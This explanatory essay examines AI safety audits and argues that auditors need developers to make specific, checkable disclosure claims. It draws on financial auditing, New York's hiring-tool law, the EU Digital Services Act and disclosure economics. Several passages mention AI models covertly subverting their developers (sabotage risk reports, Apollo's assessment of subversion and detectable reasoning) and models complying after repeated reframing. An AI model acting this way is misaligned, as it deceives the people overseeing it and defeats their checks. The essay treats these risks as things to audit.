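# Disclosure requirements and AI safety audits: why auditors need developers to make checkable claims

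## What an AI safety audit checks

In an AI safety audit, people outside the company examine what an AI developer says and does about the dangers of its models. They see things the public does not, such as internal test results or an unreleased version of a model, and state a conclusion for others to rely on. Company accounts, aircraft and food have had similar outside inspection for decades, but AI mostly has not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with more than forty authors, that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

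AI safety audits examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The dangers include criminals using a model for cyberattacks or weapons, models acting in ways nobody intended, theft of a model, and users becoming emotionally dependent on one.

### What developers publish, and who reads it

Developers make most of their public statements about safety in a few kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, the thresholds at which it will act, and what it will then do. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card, roughly what used to be called a "model card", accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer estimates how serious a danger is with its current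 models and explains why it thinks its safeguards hold. Anthropic wrote one on sabotage, the danger that a model secretly works against the people using it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed that report. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

The documents depend on one another. If a framework sets a threshold for biological weapons, for example, a reader can check the next system card to see whether the company ran the test and whether the model crossed the threshold.

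The company writes all of this itself and decides whether to include outsiders' findings. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

The readers are customers, insurers, investors and policymakers, and they want different things. An insurer has to price a policy, a hospital has to decide whether to build on the model, and a legislator may only want to know whether the company keeps its commitments. None of them can check much because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

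### Audit, verification and evaluation

The same paper defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any measurement or analysis of a model or the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets applicable standards, or both. For frontier AI, the paper adds that the auditor must be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

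Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model refuses requests for help with weapons.

To verify a developer's claim that its model refuses requests for help with weapons, an auditor first establishes which version of the model the claim covers, which filters are on, and whether "weapons" includes a question about fertiliser chemistry. The auditor then sends the model a large set of such requests, reads the replies, and may also ask for the company's own test logs. From this evidence, the auditor concludes that the claim is true, false or not shown.

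An evaluator could do her work without seeing the developer's claim. She would measure how often the model helps, how useful the help would be to someone who meant harm, and how much persistence it takes to get it. Her result describes the model's behavior, for example that it gave usable help in four out of two hundred conversations, and somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable. She also doesn't need the developer's cooperation. METR's list of evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its 2025 work on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement" and its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership".

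An audit and an evaluation may use the same prompts, but only the audit checks the results against a developer's statement, so the two can reach different conclusions. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model might refuse a request for help with a weapon at first, then comply after the user has reframed it a few times. If the developer's statement covered only single requests, an auditor would correctly find it true, even though an evaluator had found that the model helps users who keep reframing the request.

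Companies do not always distinguish verification from evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) drops the word "confirm" but keeps the reference to additional evidence. Both describe evaluation as a way to support claims the company has already made. Brundage and colleagues want an audit to verify what a company says and also evaluate what it does against outside standards, partly because a verifier has little to check if a developer makes only trivial claims.

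Some work already combines testing a model with collecting claims from its developer. When METR (2026) set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks, OpenAI also gave METR updated answers on the "key claims" in a questionnaire that METR had written for a pilot risk report.

Other writers use "audit" more loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. The paper gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, software that the US justice system used to predict reoffending. ProPublica worked from the outside, so under the stricter definition its study was an evaluation rather than an audit.

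### The parts of an audit

Accountants defined the parts of an audit long before anyone wanted to audit an AI company. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for checking things other than past financial figures. Accountants call this work an "assurance engagement" and reserve "audit" for the accounts, but the same parts apply to AI with little difficulty.

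| Part | What it is | In the weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing examined | The developer |
| Auditor ("practitioner" in the standard) | Whoever gathers the evidence and concludes | An outside testing organisation |
| Intended users | The people the auditor expects to use the report | Customers, insurers, regulators, the public |
| Thing examined | The reality behind the statement | The model and its safeguards |
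| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | The developer's policy on weapons requests, or a law |
| Evidence | The information behind the conclusion | Test transcripts, logs, interviews with staff |
| Conclusion | The auditor's stated finding | Whether the refusal claim is materially wrong |

*The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, requires at least one intended user to be someone other than the responsible party. A review that a developer commissions purely for its own engineers is therefore not an audit, even if the work is excellent.

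The standard also distinguishes the thing being examined from what is reported about it. In an "attestation engagement", someone other than the auditor, such as the company, does the measuring, and the auditor checks whether the resulting statement is materially wrong. In a "direct engagement", the auditor does the measuring. These closely resemble verification and evaluation, but a direct engagement still needs criteria and a conclusion, while an evaluation can be done without either.

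It is hard to define what an AI safety audit examines because a developer runs many models at once, including preview builds, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If an auditor shows that the public chatbot refuses weapons requests, that finding doesn't cover an internal version without the filters, and a change to the chatbot's own filters next week could make it out of date. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

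Audit criteria can come from a law, from industry practice or from the developer itself. METR (2025) reviewed experiments that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. The aim was to help determine whether a malicious actor could retrain the model past the danger thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set the thresholds and supplied the guidelines on which recommendations were in scope.

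The criteria also determine what counts as an omission. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company reported and what a proper measurement against the criteria would have given, including omissions. A company that doesn't report a failed weapons test has therefore made a misstatement only if the criteria required it to report the test.

Evidence has to be sufficient, meaning that there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning that it is good enough. A current case shows how hard that can be. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November 2026, the company announced that four outside organisations would work inside it. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people on the job for four months and publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess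 four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, that is, for covertly working against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring such behaviour out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models (some of them unreleased), training data, records of flagged behaviour, and conversations with researchers, which is much more than an ordinary tester sees. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the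 four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The limits probably matter most for the claim about internal use, because employees are the people most likely to have noticed an odd incident.

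The four organisations also serve different audiences. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish findings but work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, its "primary audience" according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's two reports are closer to the accountants' model.

An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for a conclusion has to say so. Under the IAASB standard, if a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor must decline to give any conclusion or withdraw. The developer may also control what the auditor publishes. METR disclosed at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

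### Where "verifiable claims" came from

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, and critics had begun to call the practice "ethics washing" because outsiders could not tell whether a company followed its principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed moving from principles to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements. Outsiders can use evidence and argument to judge how likely such a statement is to be true, without needing mathematical proof. The paper compares this to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, technology and institutions behind it, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

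The 2020 paper made ten recommendations, including a modest one on outside auditing, which called for a task force to work out how to conduct audits and who would pay for them. The paper noted that an auditor might test a developer's claims or compare the developer's efforts with independent standards, but acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified. It also raised the concern that developers who wanted to make concrete claims might lack the tools to support them.

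A developer may prefer to say little. One response is disclosure requirements, which are rules by which a government or private body obliges a developer to state specified information. Can an audit mean much without such rules? If they exist, which statements, made to whom, give an auditor something to test?

Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" only for information that a company publishes to everyone, but they note that others also use it for reports given privately to a regulator, as in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The terms "public disclosure" and "regulator disclosure" are clumsier but make the audience clear. For example, a developer could give an authority fifty pages on its weapons-related tests and publish one sentence about them. An auditor with access to both could compare them, but a customer could read only the published sentence.

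## Why an audit finds little when developers claim little

Suppose an AI developer's only statement about the risks of its new model is that it thought about safety before the release. An auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the minutes of two meetings where staff discussed safety, and concludes that the statement is true. A hospital deciding whether to build on the model learns almost nothing from the audit, because the statement would be true even if the company had thought about safety for only an afternoon, or had spent months on it and then ignored what its staff found.

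Brundage and colleagues give this kind of claim as their example of a trivial one. In an appendix on how auditing fits with other safety measures, they argue that verification alone has limited value if a company makes only trivial claims, or none. They think disclosure requirements can make audits more effective by giving auditors meaningful claims to check in certain key areas.

A little probability shows why a better auditor doesn't solve the problem. Say a customer wants to know whether a developer is careful or careless. When an auditor confirms one of the developer's claims, the customer should multiply her odds that the developer is careful by this ratio:

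P(claim is true | developer is careful) / P(claim is true | developer is careless)

Nearly every developer has thought about safety, including the careless ones, so confirming that a company has done so barely changes a customer's odds that it is careful. A more skilled auditor, or one with deeper access, could confirm the claim more reliably, but the customer would still only be surer that the company had thought about safety. Suppose instead the company claims that it ran a named weapons test on the version it released, and that the model stayed below a published threshold. If that would be true of 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones (invented figures), confirming it multiplies those odds by four.

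### Auditing without a claim

One objection is that an AI auditor could ignore the developer's claims, measure the model and the company's practices directly, and compare the results with a law or an industry standard. A food inspector works this way. She inspects a kitchen with a thermometer and a hygiene code instead of checking the restaurant's own claims about cleanliness.

Accountants already allow for both attestation engagements, in which the auditor examines a company's statement, and direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. If the company says nothing, only a direct engagement can go ahead. Brundage and colleagues accept this, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well as checking the company's claims.

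A food inspector can audit a company that makes no claims, because a code states how cold the fridge must be and she has the right to open it. AI auditors mostly lack an equivalent code or right of access.

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that organisations differed substantially over what counts as a dangerous capability and how much risk is acceptable, and that evaluators often did not state the line between passing and failing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a new forum of outside evaluators had each published a first statement of best practices. For now, the most usable thresholds for severe risks tend to be those that developers write into their own safety frameworks, which is why METR used OpenAI's thresholds when it reviewed the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. An auditor who sets out to ignore the company's statements may therefore end up using one of them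 as the benchmark. If the company has published no framework, the auditor has to bring her own thresholds, and the company can dispute them.

Auditors may also have little to measure if developers have kept few records. Verma and colleagues describe an industry where people often see record-keeping as slow, optional and unnecessary, because developers work on several projects at once and no rule clearly specifies what they must document.

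Access is the other gap. Brundage and colleagues sort it into several kinds:

- Black-box access lets an outsider send the model inputs and read its outputs.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning.
- White-box access covers the model's full internal workings, including its weights (the numbers that training produces).
- "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions with the safeguards removed.

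In practice, most outside evaluators had black-box access, often for days and at most for a few weeks. Developers updated models in the middle of a test, or swapped in weaker versions when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. OpenAI has since let some organisations, including Apollo Research, inside the company. They see much more, but still only what OpenAI agrees to show them.

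Even the most in-depth pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of relied partly on companies' claims. The outsiders had access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards, some non-public documents, the model's written reasoning and one staff interview. The company also attested privately, in writing, to specific claims, presumably because the outsiders had no way to measure those facts themselves. An outsider can test the model she is given, but she cannot easily establish that the company has no other, more dangerous model running internally, or that nobody threw away a bad result.

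A written claim about such facts tells the auditor which of many possible tests to run, makes someone at the company answerable if it is false, and gives employees something to contradict. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to make fewer misleading statements when their staff can safely report them to the government, but employees can't report a statement the company never made.

Attestation therefore requires disclosure, while direct auditing only benefits from it. The benefit is currently large because auditors' own criteria and access are so limited. Disclosure would matter less if regulators set numerical safety limits and gave inspectors a right of entry. Even then, someone would have to make the developer open its records, so the choice is between compelling a company to make statements and compelling it to hand over material that an auditor could use to write her own.

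Three existing audit regimes have struck that balance differently.

### Company accounts in the United States

Financial auditing is older than the laws that now require it. Brundage and colleagues trace its modern form to the nineteenth century, when overseas investors were financing American railroads. The investors wanted someone to check the railroads' books, and neither side needed a disclosure statute for that. Auditing can therefore begin with voluntary claims if investors insist on them.

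After the crash of 1929, Congress made financial disclosure compulsory. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to file a registration statement, including a balance sheet and a profit-and-loss account certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular reports from companies whose shares trade on an exchange, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce the rules. From then on, auditors could expect comparable statements from every listed company, including those that would not have disclosed voluntarily.

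A single line in those accounts contains several claims, which accountants call assertions. A company that reports $40 million in unpaid customer bills is asserting existence (the customers owe the money), completeness (it has left out no unpaid bills) and valuation ($40 million is a fair figure, given that some customers will never pay). Companies also make other assertions, such as about who owns an asset, and the auditor tests each in its own way.

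To test existence, the auditor starts from the books and works outwards, for instance by picking some of the bills and writing to the customers to confirm them. To test completeness, she works in the opposite direction, because a debt the company has hidden won't appear in the ledger. She starts from something outside the ledger, such as suppliers' invoices or payments made after the year's end, and looks for each one in the books. Valuation depends more on judgement. The auditor considers how often customers have defaulted in the past and whether this year looks worse.

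Brundage and colleagues suggest treating system cards as the AI equivalent of financial statements. Two of the assertions auditors test in financial statements, existence and completeness, show what that would involve. If a card reports a weapons test, an auditor can check that the test took place by asking for the logs. To check completeness, the auditor would start from the company's records of every test it ran and see which ones the card mentions. Accounting standards define what belongs in a balance sheet, and so what counts as an omission. For a system card, that definition has to come from a disclosure requirement or from the developer's own promise.

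None of this ensures that auditors look hard enough. Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of the cash on its books probably did not exist. EY had approved its financial statements for years, though few claims are easier to check than a bank balance. Wirecard was outside the US system, but the same problem arose within it at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $27 million from the company for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen was in effect auditing work it had helped design, for a client it badly wanted to keep.

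Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which raised the requirements for auditors' independence and limited some of their consulting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board now inspects auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, its inspectors have repeatedly complained of lax attention to detail and of box-ticking that risks missing systemic problems. Audits also have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes that is their purpose. Compulsory financial statements have given auditors plenty to check for ninety years, but auditors still sometimes fail to check it.

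### New York City's hiring tools

New York City tried to regulate hiring software by starting with audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" (roughly, software that uses machine learning to score or sort job applicants) unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

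The auditor's main job is to calculate "impact ratios" from selection rates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

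The auditor does the measuring herself, as in a direct engagement, and doesn't need the employer to claim that its tool is fair. She also has no pass mark to judge the result by, so the exercise is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the accountants' sense. The city's rules also leave her to decide much of the rest. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor or some standards body has to settle how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

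The larger problem is that employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and they don't have to publish that decision. The rules cover a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. A tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets the score overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

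Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to look at the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%. It would be natural to conclude that some 95% were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that. An employer with no report on its website might be:

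- using no such tool
- using one but unaware of the law
- using one that it has decided is outside the law
- still looking for an auditor
- sitting on an audit because its lawyers advised against publishing
- complying, but with the documents somewhere the students didn't find or in letters to applicants.

They call this "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows, rather than what the employer has done. A researcher can count only the employers who say that they comply.

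Employers also have good reason to keep quiet. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, at most about $547,500 a year on one reading of the law, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. This may explain why the published results look so good. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The reports don't show whether the tools are fair or whether employers with worse numbers decided that their tools were out of scope.

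A later, larger search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. After more than a year and hundreds of hours, they found 116 bias audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central register, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Many audits lacked data on race or sex for a sizable share of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the tools could often fall below the four-fifths line once they accounted for the applicants with missing data.

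Pooling data can also hide disparities. An auditor may combine data from several employers who use the same tool, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for blurring the differences between jobs and employers in this way. Suppose one employer's tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another's advances 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.5, which is a large disparity. Together they advance 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

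In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), city officials had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, which closely fits the null-compliance argument.

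The review also found that city officials missed most of the potential problems in audits employers had already published, a failure that better disclosure would not have fixed. According to a vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. In two years the city had received two complaints about the tools, and only 3 of 12 test calls to its helpline about the law reached the right place. The city has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

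A short compulsory statement from every employer could have removed much of the uncertainty about the other companies. Each employer would have to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it thinks the tool is exempt, explain why. An auditor or official could then check a sample of the declarations.

### Online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies most strictly to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Each must first write a yearly assessment of the "systemic risks" its service creates, then reduce the risks it finds. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) lists the risk categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections and public security; and harm to health, well-being and victims of gender-based violence.

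Every year the platform must then hire an independent auditor to assess whether it met its obligations. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes the standard for this assessment, "a reasonable level of assurance." The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't positive, the auditor must recommend fixes and a timetable for them. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion can disclaim one.

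In the first round of audits, in 2024, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion in every one of the 19 reports except Wikipedia's. In the second round, they gave negative opinions to 19 platforms and a fully positive opinion to only one, the webcam site Stripchat. These counts come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which comes from KPMG, one of the firms that carry out the audits.

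The risk assessments passed much more easily. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) tabulates the first-round opinions on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most were positive or positive with comments. Only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative opinion, and auditors gave no opinion on four providers that the European Commission was already investigating. The auditors had checked whether a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law's formal requirements, all of which a platform could do with a poor assessment.

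Part of the reason is that the law left the content of the assessments open. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* describes some as very short and others as very long, and some platforms did not say how likely each risk was or how much damage it would do. Auditors of those platforms had no estimate of likelihood to dispute. Platforms also helped set the standards they were audited against. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points to compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves, and Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* attributes significant variation in some benchmarks to platforms interpreting the same terms differently.

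*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four first-round audits, EY's of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's of TikTok, on a few duties that depend on how algorithms behave. One duty forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had typed in, so showing these advertisements to a twelve-year-old who claimed to be twenty would not count as a breach. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or accuracy figure.

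The Meta reading is another example of a trivial claim. The law required the company to make a statement, but the definition left that statement with little content.

Another duty requires platforms to let users change how the system recommends content to them. In two nearly identical reports, EY confirmed that Facebook and Instagram offered this option and that users could find it easily. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings. KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence about all of TikTok's changes to its recommender during the period to tell whether the options had worked throughout. TikTok got a negative conclusion where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones even though their systems were about as hard to verify. Four reports from two firms are a small sample, and Solarova and colleagues could read only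 the public versions, while the confidential annexes may hold better evidence. The pattern is still worrying because it penalises the platform whose auditor was frank.

An auditor who relies on what a platform says about its own system can also end up using the platform's claims to check the platform's claims. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. For 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, TikTok said the user had commented on similar ones, though those accounts had never commented on anything. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes long-standing doubts about the reliability and completeness of platforms' data, and sustained calls for someone to verify it. The DSA audits partly answer those calls, but Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, which wouldn't depend on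 what the platform says about itself.

There are signs that audits became stricter in the third round. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe how Pornhub again declined to introduce age checks across its site, arguing in its risk assessment that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. By then the Commission had published detailed guidelines on protecting children online, and most companies were comparing their own processes with them. FTI therefore had a written argument from the company to assess, and outside expectations had become much clearer. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether the platforms keep anyone safe.

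### Other explanations for the outcomes

The regimes differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of requiring more disclosure.

| | US company accounts | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must state | Standard accounts, every year | An audit summary and a notice to applicants, if it judges its tool covered | A yearly assessment of its own risks |
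| Who decides whether the rules apply | Congress and the regulator | In practice, the employer | The European Commission, from user numbers |
| What the auditor judges against | Detailed accounting standards | A formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, some precise and some very open |
| Who follows up | The regulator, the auditors' own inspectors, and investors in court | A city department, mostly after complaints | The European Commission and national regulators |

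Uncertainty about which employers are covered probably explains more of New York's result than anything else. The Commission publishes a list of the platforms that must comply with the DSA, so outsiders can tell when an audit is missing, as Temu's was in the second round. Nobody has such a list for New York. This could be called a disclosure problem, because outsiders don't know which employers use a covered tool, but the city could also have solved it by defining coverage in a way that outsiders could check.

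Enforcement differs just as much. A US company that stops filing accounts risks losing its access to the stock market, and its investors can sue if the accounts are false. Local Law 144 gives job applicants no right to sue, and they are unlikely to know that a tool rejected them. In Europe, Scott (2026), in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, blames the DSA's weak results so far on slow national governments, politics inside the Commission and shrinking research funds. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, adds that American platforms have been reluctant to cooperate, and that the Trump administration's threats of trade retaliation may further weaken their incentive to do so. If they are right, sharper risk assessments would not help much while nobody acts on them. But Quaritsch also thinks too little disclosure is a problem,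 because outsiders still can't see enough of what happens on platforms around elections to judge whether the safeguards suffice.

Some of the vagueness in the first DSA audit reports may also be due to the profession being new. DSA auditors have had only three rounds of audits, whereas accountants have had generations to argue about what "valuation" means. Scott himself thinks success under the DSA will take years rather than months.

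Audits are also less informative when the thing being audited keeps changing, as AI systems and platforms do and last year's accounts do not. Platforms constantly adjust their recommender systems and retrain them on new data, so a test in March may be a poor guide to how a system behaves in June. The DSA auditors worked under ISAE 3000, the IAASB standard, and Solarova and colleagues argue that its methods of checking documents and controls at one moment suit systems that don't change. Better disclosure would not remove this difficulty, but if platforms had to report every significant change, auditors would at least know when to check again.

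In each of these regimes the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so this arrangement, though a popular explanation, can't explain why one regime produces fuller audits than another. It may well have contributed to Enron, and perhaps to the generous readings of "reasonable certainty".

A comparison within a single regime avoids some of these problems. In the first DSA round, the same firms audited the same platforms under the same law, and the negative findings stood out in areas such as the tools for reporting illegal content and the terms and conditions, according to KPMG. The law describes fairly exactly what a platform must provide in these areas, and an auditor can report a post and see what happens. Auditors found much less to object to on systemic risks, where each platform largely decided what its assessment would contain. This is the best evidence in the three regimes that specific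 requirements lead to more informative audits. The evidence is imperfect, because the risk to an election is also much harder to judge than a reporting button, and an auditor might have struggled with it however precisely the platform had been required to describe it.

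## Why developers volunteer too few checkable claims

Auditors wouldn't need disclosure rules if developers volunteered enough checkable claims, and a well-known argument in economics implies that they would. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed it independently. The argument concerns a seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it to customers for free.

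Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, but customers know only the spread, and they pay in proportion to the score they expect. A developer can prove its score or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If every developer kept quiet, customers would assume each had a score of 50. A developer with a score of 90 would lose money that way, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 50. Customers then infer that the silent developers score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. This gives everyone above 25 a reason to publish, which lowers the average of the silent developers to 12.5, and so on. Eventually only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this "unravelling". No law is needed to make developers publish, because customers assume that any developer that stays silent has the lowest possible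 score.

The result holds only if publishing is free, customers know that the developer has a score to publish, the score can be proven, and customers notice silence and act on it. Frontier AI fits all of these conditions poorly.

### When publishing has a cost

Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because it takes staff time or teaches competitors something. Robert Verrecchia (1983) analysed this kind of case in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Call the score at which developers start to publish t. A developer with exactly that score gets t − 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, customers give it the average score of the silent developers, which is t/2. At the threshold the two are equal:

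t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and customers treat all of them as 10s. Publishing costs 10, so a developer with a score of 15 would get only 5 by publishing, compared with 10 by staying silent. The score below which developers stay silent is always twice the cost of publishing. At a cost of 25, half of the developers stay silent, and at 50 nobody gains by publishing.

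The least safe developers are the ones that don't disclose. Customers know that these developers are unsafe on average, but can't tell one with a safety score of 2 from one with a score of 19. An auditor who relies on voluntary claims has the least to check at the companies where a check would matter most.

### When some developers haven't run the test

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that customers know the seller has something to report. Suppose publishing is free again, but only half of the developers have tested their models. The others don't know their scores and can't prove they haven't tested. A customer who sees no result can't tell whether the developer is hiding a bad one or never ran the test.

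Take 200 developers, of whom 100 have tested. The untested ones have an average score of 50. Among the tested ones, those below some threshold t hide their results. There are t of them, with an average score of t/2. Customers give every silent developer the average of the two groups combined, and a tested developer right at the threshold does equally well by publishing or hiding:

(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t) = t

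This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives a t of about 41.

So 41 of the 100 tested developers hide their results even though publishing is free. Outsiders treat a developer that knows its score is 10 as if it had scored 41, because they can't distinguish it from the hundred that never tested. New York's employers benefit from similar confusion, since an employer with no bias audit on its website might have a bad audit or might not use a hiring tool.

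A disclosure law may have to require developers to run tests as well as publish the results. If it only required them to publish the results of any test they ran, customers would know that a silent developer hadn't tested, and would treat it as if it had scored 50. A developer that tested would also expect to score 50 on average, but it would have to pay for the test, so it would do better not to test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this point in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985).

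### When nobody can prove the claim

We have assumed so far that all published scores are true. If customers can't check them, a developer that scored 15 can claim a 90.

A careless developer can claim to be safe for less money than a careful one spends to make the same claim truthfully. Suppose a careful company spends $5 million on tests and then writes that it tested its model extensively. A careless company can write the same sentence without spending anything. Customers who can't tell the two apart won't pay extra for either, so the careful company can't recover its $5 million through higher prices. Adding detail helps only a little, because a competitor can invent details too. Some US state laws now penalize false statements, which makes inventing details riskier, but someone still has to discover that a statement is false.

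An auditor can supply the missing proof, so claims and audits depend on each other about equally. It is hard to establish either one first, because a developer gets little credit for a specific claim until customers trust the auditors, and auditors have little to work on until developers make specific claims.

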